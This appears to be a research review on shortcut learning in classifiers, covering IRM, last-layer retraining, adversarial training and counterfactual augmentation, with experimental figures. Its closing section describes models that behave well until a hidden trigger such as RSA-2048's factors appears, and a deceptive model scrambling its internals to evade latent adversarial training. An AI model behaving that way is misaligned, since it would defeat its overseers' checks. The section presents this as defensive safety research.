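The gradient in the penalty is zero when slightly rescaling all the predictions would not reduce the loss in that environment. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

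### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model that identified every digit correctly would score 75%. They chose colours that agreed with the final label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, colour agreed with the label for 10% of the images.

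Colour is thus the better predictor in training, and more data of the same kind would not change that. An ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test. With the invariance penalty, the scores were 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on greyscale digits scored 73.5% and 73.0%, so the penalty closed most of the gap in test accuracy, even though nobody had specified that colour was the spurious feature.

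In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the problem to two inputs, digit and colour, each either +1 or −1. A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data, with squared error, predicts 0.89 when both inputs are +1 and −0.31 when the digit is +1 and the colour is −1. The sign of its prediction always matches the colour. The invariant predictor outputs 0.5 or −0.5, depending only on the digit.

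In the environment where colour is 90% reliable, the pooled predictor is underconfident, and multiplying its outputs by 1.07 would reduce the loss. In the 80% environment it is overconfident, and the best multiplier is 0.92. The gradients of the loss with respect to the multiplier, taken at 1, are −0.042 and +0.042, while the digit-only predictor has a gradient of zero in both environments. The penalty squares these gradients, which makes the difference between the two predictors tiny, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 87 before the digit-only predictor scores better than the pooled one.

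### What the penalty misses

The ideal objective requires the readout to be the best of all functions of $\Phi$, whereas the penalty only checks whether rescaling the readout would improve it. Kamath and colleagues show that, because of this gap, training with the penalty can do worse than ordinary training. In their example, the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

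| | Ordinary training | Ideal objective | Penalty at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when digit and colour are both +1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Output when digit is +1 and colour −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Change in output when colour flips | 0.49 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Loss in the two training environments | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.17 |
| Loss in the test environment | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

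The penalized predictor is too confident when digit and colour agree and too cautious when they disagree. The two errors cancel, so rescaling would help in neither environment. Adding more environments of this kind doesn't expose the problem, because both sides of the zero-gradient condition are linear in the reliability of the colour. A predictor that satisfies the condition at two reliabilities therefore satisfies it at all of them.

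All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers here and differ only in confidence. The damage was also milder in real networks. On digits coloured to match this example, Kamath and colleagues found that training with the penalty gave about the same test loss as ordinary training, although it did worse when the network processed digit and colour separately. On the original coloured digits, training with the penalty clearly beat ordinary training.

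Another difficulty is that in a finite sample, the digit's reliability will differ slightly between environments, so no useful predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by changing the digit's error rate from 25% everywhere to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% in three environments, with similar small changes to colour. The full-strength penalty then selected a predictor that outputs zero for every image. Something similar can happen in training. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that under one optimization scheme, a model trained with the penalty on coloured digits had a loss of 0.69 in both training and test. This is $\ln 2$, the loss of a model that gives both classes equal probability on every image.

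### Too few environments and nonlinear features

Even the ideal constraint can allow a shortcut if the spurious features have enough dimensions. Suppose a photograph has two background features, the colour of the ground and the height of the horizon, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1. For waterbirds, their averages are 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in another. For landbirds, the averages have the opposite signs. The sum of the two features therefore averages 3 for waterbirds and −3 for landbirds in both environments. A classifier that uses only this sum is right 98% of the time in each environment, and the best readout on the sum is the same in both.

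If shape has an average of 1.5 and the same noise, a shape-only classifier is right 93% of the time. The background-only classifier satisfies the invariance constraint and has a lower error than the shape-only classifier. In a new environment with averages of −1 and −2, the background-only classifier would be right 2% of the time. Including that environment in training would rule out this classifier.

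*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves the general result for Gaussian features that reach the model through a linear transformation, with unlimited data. If there are more environments than spurious dimensions, then under mild conditions any useful linear solution ignores the spurious features. If there are as many or fewer, and the spurious features' averages in each environment are linearly independent, the best solution to the objective necessarily uses the spurious features. Photographs surely have more than two spurious dimensions, so two collections would rarely be enough under this model. The coloured digits were a favourable case because colour varied in only one way.

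For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores the spurious features on inputs near the training data and uses them on all others. The fraction of the training data on which it differs from the ideal invariant predictor shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious dimensions, so its penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from all the training environments, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model. If the spurious correlation reverses strongly enough there, the model is wrong on almost every input.

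This proof shows only that such a model exists, and gradient descent may never find it. Still, it shows that a low penalty cannot guarantee good behaviour outside the range of spurious values that the environments cover. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the environments covered the whole range, ordinary training could be expected to do just as well as training with the penalty.

### How the methods compare with tuned ordinary training

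Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including the invariance penalty, on seven image datasets. They gave every method the same tuning budget and trained 45,900 networks. When they chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the penalty averaged 66.0%. They also tried two other ways of choosing settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three.

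Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested both ways of choosing settings on the coloured digits. When they used the training environments, ordinary training averaged 52.0% and the penalty 51.8% across the held-out environments. When they used images from the test environment, the averages were 58.5% and 70.2%. The penalty's advantage therefore depended on information about the environment it was supposed to handle unseen. A developer who selects models by their accuracy in training will tend to pick one that uses colour.

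The averages are weaker evidence about shortcuts than they appear. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the other six datasets, a change of environment alters the images but probably not how they relate to the labels, so ordinary training is less likely to lose accuracy there by relying on shortcuts.

Researchers still use the penalty as a baseline, for example in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026). Roder and Schweighofer recently ran a more direct test of two related methods on Waterbirds. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, and CORAL aligns the statistics of representations across backgrounds. With the 240 counterexamples in the training set, worst-group accuracy was 82.2% for Group DRO and 78.4% for CORAL, against 74.9% for ordinary training. Without them, it was 27.6% for Group DRO and 22.0% for CORAL, below the 33.4% of ordinary training. Both methods received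 background labels for every image, but these labels can't help when each kind of bird appears on only one background.

### Fine-tuning on many kinds of shortcut

Developers can also create the missing variation. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested whether training a model on many spurious correlations helps it handle new ones. They started with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed due to a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each candidate, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue reduced the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

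They then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, and tested them on kinds of correlation that were not in the fine-tuning data. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original misleading questions and on ordinary questions from the same sources.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen: misleading | Qwen: ordinary | Llama: misleading | Llama: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
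| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Original misleading images | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated misleading images | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

The control with ordinary questions makes it unlikely that extra training alone explains the gains. The generated set had ten times as many images as the original, so its larger gain may come from the number of images as well as the kind.

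Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had relied on shortcuts there. But the models may instead have learned a new shortcut. In the generated set, the answer that the prominent cue suggests is always wrong, so a model could do well by rejecting whatever answer looks obvious. This would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is often right. The shortcut works less well on the mixed set, and with that set the loss on ordinary questions was indeed about half as large.

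### Swapping the background

Roder and Schweighofer changed the spurious feature, the background, while keeping the bird. One annotator marked which patches in a 16-by-16 grid contained the bird in each of 287 Waterbirds images. A small network learned from these marks to separate the birds from the backgrounds in the whole training set. A second network filled in the backgrounds where the birds had been, and they then pasted birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds throughout training.

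Worst-group accuracy rose to 93.0% with the counterexamples in the training set. Without them it reached 92.2%, nearly three times the figure for ordinary training. Overall accuracy also improved. When the classifier was a vision transformer, a different kind of network, the gain without counterexamples was similar, from 21.4% to 89.8%. Swapping did not help on an easy dog-breed task where ordinary training already reached 89.1%.

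The marking took a little over four hours. The main experiments, including those on the competing methods, took about 300 GPU-hours, and early trials and tuning took another 100. Roder and Schweighofer tuned every method partly by worst-group accuracy on validation images, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's caution about using information from outside the training distribution applies here too. This tuning cannot explain the gap to the other methods, which had the same advantage.

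The random pasting worked without natural counterexamples because the annotator had specified which part of the image determines the label.

### When a concept perturbation acts as an environment

Arjovsky and colleagues require, among other conditions, that a change to the data used to create a new environment keep the average label given its direct causes the same. To meet these conditions, a perturbation in concept space with the label held fixed must change the spurious concept's relation to the label, leave the core concept unchanged, and keep the label correct.

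The two-input version of the coloured digits shows why the target matters. We pool the two training environments, so that the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour agrees 85% of the time, and fit a linear readout by squared error. We then add random noise of variance 1 to one or both inputs without changing the label. The last column gives accuracy on clean data in which colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

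| Change during training | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Accuracy when colour reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.60 | 10% |
| Noise on both | 0.19 | 0.32 | 10% |
| Noise on digit only | 0.14 | 0.65 | 10% |
| Noise on colour only | 0.40 | 0.28 | 75% |
| Colour replaced at random | 0.50 | 0 | 75% |

Adding noise to the colour weakens the shortcut but does not remove it, because the noisy colour still carries some information about the label. Replacing the colour at random, as background swapping does with backgrounds, removes all of that information. Shifting every example by the same amount along the colour direction would achieve little, because red and green would stay as far apart as before and still go with the same labels.

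Augmentations that don't target the background can also fail in practice. Roder and Schweighofer trained on Waterbirds without counterexamples, augmenting the data with blended images, pasted patches and altered colours. Worst-group accuracy was 15.9%, less than half that of ordinary training. They suspect that these augmentations strengthened the bias towards backgrounds, which would be a case of entrenchment, but they did not test this.

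They tested what happens when the masks separating bird from background are faulty. Including some background with the bird did little harm, but cutting off parts of the bird sharply reduced worst-group accuracy. Masks that cut off parts of the bird damage the core feature and can leave pieces of one bird in the background used for another.

A concept direction can fail in the same way. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that shape and background are each +1 or −1 in the representation, and that a developer estimates the background direction by the usual difference of averages. In the full Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, against 2% of the birds on land, so the estimated direction changes shape by 1.67 for every change of 2 in background. Moving a landbird from land to water along this direction would change its shape from −1 to +0.67, so "landbird" would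 no longer be the right label.

Comparing only birds of the same class removes this error, but it requires counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land. Without them, the average difference between water and land backgrounds is identical to the average difference between waterbirds and landbirds. The developer then needs information from outside the dataset, such as masks or images of empty landscapes, to find a direction that changes the background but not the bird.

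## Experiments on classifiers trained with known shortcuts

A network trained only on images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land can still learn to tell the birds apart. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each version and measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images of the same birds against plain grey.

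| Training backgrounds that match the bird | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without counterexamples recognized birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the one trained on balanced data, but it failed on ordinary images because a conflicting background often outweighed the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a class was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that the final layer adds fairly separate evidence from the bird and the background.

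The networks may have learned few of their bird features from Waterbirds, because they had already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes many bird species. A second experiment used networks without such pretraining. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When each top digit always appeared with the same bottom class in training, all the networks used only the top half, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%.

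Kirichenko and colleagues then froze these networks and trained a linear classifier on the final representation, using balanced data. The classifier recovered the digits and the clothes with high accuracy, even though the networks had ignored them, but not the cars and trucks. When the halves agreed in 99% or 95% of training images, it recovered all three. A network can therefore encode a core feature and barely use it, but if the feature is hard enough to learn and no training image contradicts the shortcut, the network may not encode it well.

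### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues used the same idea to repair trained networks. They retrained only the final linear layer, from scratch, on a small dataset in which every group had the same size. Besides Waterbirds, they tried the method on CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature), MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the spurious feature) and CivilComments (toxic comments, with mentions of demographic groups as the spurious feature).

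| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The overall figures weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works, so giving up the shortcut lowers overall accuracy somewhat. In 2022 the result went against a common view that shortcuts come from poor representations and that the whole network needs special training to avoid them.

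Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) later tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that when shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified only 21.4% of images by shape. Retraining its last layer on images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Much of what a network needs to classify by shape apparently has to be learned below the last layer.

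### How an easy feature holds back a harder one

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, explain mathematically why the core feature can lag so far behind. Each input in their model is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two:

$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

The label is +1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ and −1 when they agree, which is the logical function XOR. Neither predicts the label on its own. The third number, $x_3$, is the spurious feature and equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise. A network can use $x_3$ directly but has to combine $x_1$ and $x_2$ to use them.

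LaBonte and Muthukumar study a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on fresh random batches. They prove that if counterexamples are rare enough ($\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$), the network still relies on the spurious feature after as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without that feature. As $d$ grows, its accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and to 0% on the others.

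This happens because, under the logistic loss, an example influences the weights in proportion to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong answer. That probability starts at one half for every example. The spurious feature then grows exponentially, and the network soon confidently classifies the matching examples. These examples make up nearly all the data, and they now have little influence on further learning, including learning of the core feature.

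With a fixed share of counterexamples, the spurious feature eventually stops growing. Suppose the network uses only that feature and 5% of the examples contradict it. Growth stops when the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 5% on matching examples and 95% on counterexamples, because the two groups then pull on the spurious feature with equal force in opposite directions. Both groups still pull the core feature the same way, with a combined strength of

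$$2\lambda(1-\lambda) = 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

compared with 0.5 at the start. For an idealized single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate when the core feature overtakes the spurious one:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\right)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

Here $w_0$ is the initial strength of the core feature, and $\tau^*$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With $w_0 = 0.01$, $\tau^*$ is about 18 when 5% of the examples are counterexamples, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are. It grows without limit as the share of counterexamples goes to zero.

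The full network behaved similarly in simulations with $d = 100$. When counterexamples were common enough, several neurons learned the core feature around step 500. The spurious feature weakened but did not disappear, and the neurons divided into two sets, one for each feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved that a full network learns the core feature late, retains the spurious one or divides its neurons in this way.

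In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on a range of logical functions. Given unlimited fresh data, the networks learned the core feature perfectly even when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time. But the spurious feature slowed learning, even when it was nearly as complex as the core feature, and on datasets of limited size this delay led to worse final performance. The final layer often kept its weights on the spurious neurons after the network had mastered the core feature, especially when the correlation was strong. Retraining the last layer helped mainly by reducing those weights.

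Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a shortcut is gone. A network may classify every group correctly while one set of neurons still computes the background, and a little more training on data in which the background predicts the label could make the network rely on it again.

### What perturbation can and cannot repair

Last-layer retraining works because fitting the final layer to balanced data favours the core feature. Randomizing the background coordinate while holding the label fixed can have a similar effect, as randomizing colour did in the two-input example.

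This works only if the representation contains something else that predicts the label. Suppose the layers below the perturbation give a waterbird and a landbird on the same lake the same representation $h$. Then both birds have the same set of perturbed versions $h + \delta$, and no final layer can classify both correctly. The perturbation affects which of the available features the final layer relies on, but it adds no information about the bird. The cars and trucks that always appeared with a matching digit come close to this case.

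If the layers below the perturbation also train, they can still learn the missing feature from the images. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis suggests how perturbation might help. When the model uses a shortcut confidently, examples where the shortcut matches the label have little influence on training. Randomizing the shortcut's direction would make those examples difficult again. While the core feature is still absent, the probability of a wrong answer would move back towards one half, which would restore the training signal for the core feature. This is an inference from their formulas, and it requires that the background direction not also contain the beginnings of the core feature.

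A worst-case perturbation in any direction is less promising, because a feature that has only started to form has small values and is easy to erase. Elimadi (2026) demonstrates this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* with small networks that had to reconstruct 100 input features from a 20-dimensional hidden layer. Thirty features were strong and seventy were weak, with values 30 times smaller. After adversarial training, the networks had dropped exactly the seventy weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

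The perturbation limit was more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the loss of the weak features is not very surprising. The experiment also has no labels, so its features cannot be divided into core and spurious ones. But it does show that adversarial training can select features by the size of their signal. If a network's background signal is strong and its shape signal is weak, this selection would remove shape, the core feature, from the representation, and retraining the last layer could not restore it.

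### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether their theorem, that adversarial training makes a linear model rely on spurious features, also holds for real image networks. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with either a Euclidean or a per-coordinate limit on pixel changes. They compared twenty such networks, covering five limit sizes for each pairing of architecture and limit type, with ordinarily trained versions.

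Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so a low score on unusual images proves little by itself. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each network's accuracy on unusual images by its accuracy on ordinary ones. This ratio was about the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to the whole picture but leaves each object in its usual surroundings. The adversarially trained networks had a lower ratio on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs people took of household objects in their homes, with unfamiliar backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

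The contrast makes a general weakness on unusual images an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the background. A network could do badly on ObjectNet because it handles rotated chairs poorly. Moayeri and colleagues count rotation and viewpoint among the spurious features, which is reasonable for their purposes but less useful for learning about backgrounds.

The test on ImageNet-9 is cleaner. This dataset groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and includes images with the object pasted onto a new background. In one set the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other it comes from an image of a random class. Both sets contain the same kind of pasting, so the drop in accuracy from the first to the second, called the background gap, measures the effect of a mismatched background. A ResNet-50 trained with a Euclidean limit of 5 lost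 18.9% of its accuracy, while the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues froze each network, trained a new final layer on the usual training set, and compared accuracy on matching and conflicting backgrounds. The table shows how many of the ten networks of each kind had a larger gap between the two accuracies than the ordinarily trained network.

| Test | Euclidean limit | Per-coordinate limit |
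|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On both datasets, the gap grew almost steadily with the size of the limit. The twenty networks are not independent evidence, since they share two architectures and one training set. Even so, the results under a Euclidean limit are consistent and in the direction the theorem predicts. The results under a per-coordinate limit are hardly different from chance, which is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that such perturbations can help or hurt depending on how easy each feature is to separate.

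Another test added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared how much accuracy fell. On RIVAL10, a dataset with ten classes, both kinds of adversarial training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand classes, only training with a Euclidean limit had this effect. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that backgrounds have a smaller scale in the second dataset because, with so many classes, a small change can make a background resemble that of another class. That would fit their theory, in which a per-coordinate limit favours spurious features only if their scale is large, but they made the conjecture after seeing the result.

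These findings are the most direct evidence so far for entrenchment in image classifiers, but they do not show what happened inside the networks. Adversarial training could have widened the Waterbirds gap by weakening the bird features, as in Elimadi's small networks, or by making the background features more prominent while leaving the bird features intact. Moayeri and colleagues trained the final layer on data that rewards using the background, so either change could have widened the gap. Retraining the final layer on balanced groups could distinguish the two explanations, because the gap would close if the bird features were still there and stay wide if the network had lost them.

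### A colour cue that raises robustness

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether a shortcut can make a network more robust. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They slightly raised the red values in most images from the first five classes and the green values in most images from the other five, and swapped the colours in the remaining images. They varied the share of swapped images to control how well the colour predicted the class. The test images had the same mix, so the colour predicted their class equally well.

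Networks were more accurate when the colour cue was more reliable, both on unperturbed images and under attack. The increase in accuracy from the least to the most reliable cue was larger under attack, up to four times the increase on unperturbed images.

Many researchers had attributed vulnerability to attacks to spurious correlations, because they thought networks learn faint patterns that an attacker can easily alter. The colour experiment shows that some other spurious features make networks more robust. The experiment is artificial, and its tint only separates one half of the classes from the other, so it cannot identify an individual class. Still, anyone who compared these networks by robustness alone would have preferred those with the most reliable shortcut.

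### Training on plausible counterfactuals

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, report a better outcome from a different kind of perturbation. A counterfactual for an image is an altered version that the classifier puts in another class. Sadiku and colleagues look for alterations that also make the image resemble real members of the new class. Given an image $x$ and a target label $\tilde y$, they solve

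$$\tilde x = \arg\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + \gamma L(x',\tilde y) - \tau\,\hat q(x',\tilde y) + \beta\lVert x'-x\rVert_0$$

The first term keeps the new image close to the old one, and the second pushes the classifier's prediction towards the target label. The third uses $\hat q$, an estimate of how typical the new image is of the target class. The last term counts the altered values, so the method tends to change a few pixels a lot rather than all of them slightly.

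Unlike the alterations Sadiku and colleagues use, the small perturbations in adversarial training have a fixed size limit, don't have to look like real images of any class, and keep the original label. Sadiku and colleagues give the altered image its target label. If their method makes a waterbird look like a landbird, they train the classifier to label it a landbird. The label therefore follows the core feature, at least when the alteration really changes the bird. In the theory of Moayeri and colleagues, the fixed label was what pulled the linear model towards the background.

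Sadiku and colleagues trained networks only on altered images with their target labels, then tested them on unaltered Waterbirds images with the correct labels. For comparison, they repeated this with adversarial perturbations and with simpler counterfactuals that need not be plausible.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 65.0% | 87.6% |
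| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 56.6% | 86.1% |
| Adversarial, per-coordinate limit | 61.7% | 86.0% |
| Simple counterfactuals | 63.0% | 88.6% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 76.1% | 86.5% |

The paper reports a 12% improvement over ordinary training, but its table implies 11 percentage points. Either figure makes the method look better than it is, because the baseline is weak. Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% from ordinary training of the same architecture, almost as high as the result with plausible counterfactuals here. They then got 92.9% by retraining the last layer. Sadiku and colleagues do not claim an improvement over ordinary training on a second dataset, in which big dogs usually appear outdoors and small dogs indoors.

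Comparing the kinds of perturbation with each other is more informative than comparing them with ordinary training. All the altered datasets used target labels, so the labels alone cannot explain why plausible counterfactuals did 13 to 19 points better than the others. But the plausible counterfactuals were also sparser, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from making images look typical of the target class or from concentrating the changes in a few pixels.

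It is also unclear why plausible changes should affect the bird more than the background. In Waterbirds, a typical landbird stands on land, so an estimate of what is typical also rewards changing the background. One explanation may be that changing the bird requires altering fewer pixels. Sadiku and colleagues show heat maps that highlight the bird for their network and the surroundings for the others, which fits the accuracy figures but covers only a few images. It is also uncertain how the target labels were chosen. The method's definition requires an incorrect target label, but the description of the experiments says targets were chosen uniformly at random, which is a different procedure when there are two classes.

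### Confidence and the background

Inverse adversarial training searches for a small change to an image that makes the network more confident in the correct label, then trains the network to match that confident answer under attack. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined where this confidence comes from by computing heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction and measuring their overlap with the background. The overlap grew as the inverse perturbation became stronger, and it grew more in a network trained with inverse adversarial training than in one trained with standard adversarial training.

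The entrenchment hypothesis predicts this behaviour, since the search does not distinguish an object from its surroundings. However, heat maps are only indirect evidence that the model uses a region, because a region can be highlighted without determining the model's answer.

Luo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell a lot for some classes but hardly changed or improved for others. They conclude that a background can be useful context for one class and a misleading cue for another, and that training should not suppress all of it. Their method estimates the role of the background in each image and adjusts how much of its contribution to subtract. On CIFAR-10 it reached 54.6% accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks, 1.5 points more than an earlier method that always subtracts the full contribution.

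The estimate can easily miss a shortcut that works well on the training data. It compares a classifier's confidence in the correct label with and without the object, and treats the background as supportive or neutral whenever the object adds any confidence. Suppose a classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 90% for a lake alone and 95% for a lake with a bird. The estimate then counts the lake as harmless, although the classifier is almost as confident without the bird. Higher accuracy under attack does not rule out a shortcut either, as the colour cue showed.

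### Simpler networks and smaller circuits

If adversarial training removes features, a robust network might at least be easier to inspect for shortcuts. The best evidence on this comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, rather than from an image classifier. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion words and word fragments. Elimadi trained one copy normally and others on worst-case perturbations of the input vectors that represent each word or fragment.

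The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The ordinary copy and the most robust copy both succeeded on more than 99% of prompts. Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind this behaviour, a set of connections that can reproduce it while all other connections carry values from a prompt with the names swapped. The table shows how many connections are needed to reproduce a given share of the behaviour.

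| Share of the behaviour | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The search tried only certain circuit sizes, so circuits reported as the same size may not be exactly the same size. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared with other perturbation sizes and with a second collection of training text. On another task, which is to continue a date with a later year, the robust copy performed clearly worse, scoring 0.44 against 0.67.

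A smaller circuit could make it easier to find out what a model relies on, but we can't tell from its size whether the model relies on the right features. A bird classifier that relies only on the background needs no neurons for beaks or feet, so it might well have the smallest circuit.

### From pixels to concepts

Image datasets are well suited to measuring whether a network uses a shortcut. An experimenter who pastes a bird onto a background knows which feature is core and can change the bird or the background alone. Interpreting the result requires no theory about the network's hidden layers. The ImageNet-9 test and the background swapping that helped on Waterbirds both depend on this control. Experimenters can also measure what a network encodes but does not use by freezing it and retraining its last layer.

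Perturbing pixels is a poor substitute for perturbing concepts, though, because the size limit applies in the wrong place. Let $\phi$ be a concept direction of length one in a hidden layer, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the representation responds to small changes in the image. A pixel change $\delta$ moves the representation along $\phi$ by about $\phi^\top J\delta$. The largest movement within the limit is therefore about

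$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon} \phi^\top J\delta = \epsilon\,\lVert J^\top\phi\rVert_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The quantity $\lVert J^\top\phi\rVert_q$ differs between concepts and between images, and it changes as the network trains. If it is 0.5 for shape and 0.1 for background, the same pixel limit allows five times as much movement in shape. In linear regression, a model relies more on the spurious feature when the core feature is easier to change. The networks of Moayeri and colleagues may have become more reliant on backgrounds for this reason. If so, their results would not carry over to a procedure that moves only the background. A developer who perturbs a hidden layer directly can choose the direction and distance of the movement, which pixel perturbation leaves to the network.

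An experiment with faces comes closer to perturbing a named concept, though it still does so by changing pixels. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) examines a smile classifier that also responds to gender in some images. Noise designed to mislead a separate gender classifier also misled the smile classifier. After fine-tuning on adversarial counterfactuals, the smile classifier's predictions changed less as the noise grew stronger. This kind of test can check for a specific shortcut without anyone swapping parts of an image by hand. But a classifier could pass it by becoming insensitive to this type of noise while still responding to gender in unaltered photographs.

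## Experiments that perturb hidden layers

Some failures are almost impossible to trigger through a model's inputs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody had published its factors. Adversarial training cannot produce such an input without factoring the number, but someone may publish the factors once the model is in use.

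Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a situation in which the model would misbehave, instead of producing a concrete input. He called this description a pseudo-input. The adversary must be able to find a bad pseudo-input easily if one exists, and a good model must be able to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs. "An input that contains these factors" would meet these conditions, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" would not, because no model could behave acceptably on them.

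*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) applies the idea to hidden layers. A model called the Surgeon alters the internal activations of a model in training, the Agent, to make its output as bad as possible. The Agent then trains to behave well despite the alteration. In the RSA-2048 case, the Surgeon doesn't need the factors, because the Agent must contain an internal switch between good and bad behaviour that the Surgeon only has to find and flip.

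A Surgeon without limits could always produce the bad output by writing it directly into the last layer. Jermyn therefore suggests keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. He also expects the method to fail against a model that already deceives robustly, because such a model might scramble its internal computations, so training would have to start before the model became robustly deceptive.

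### Whether the internal search is easier

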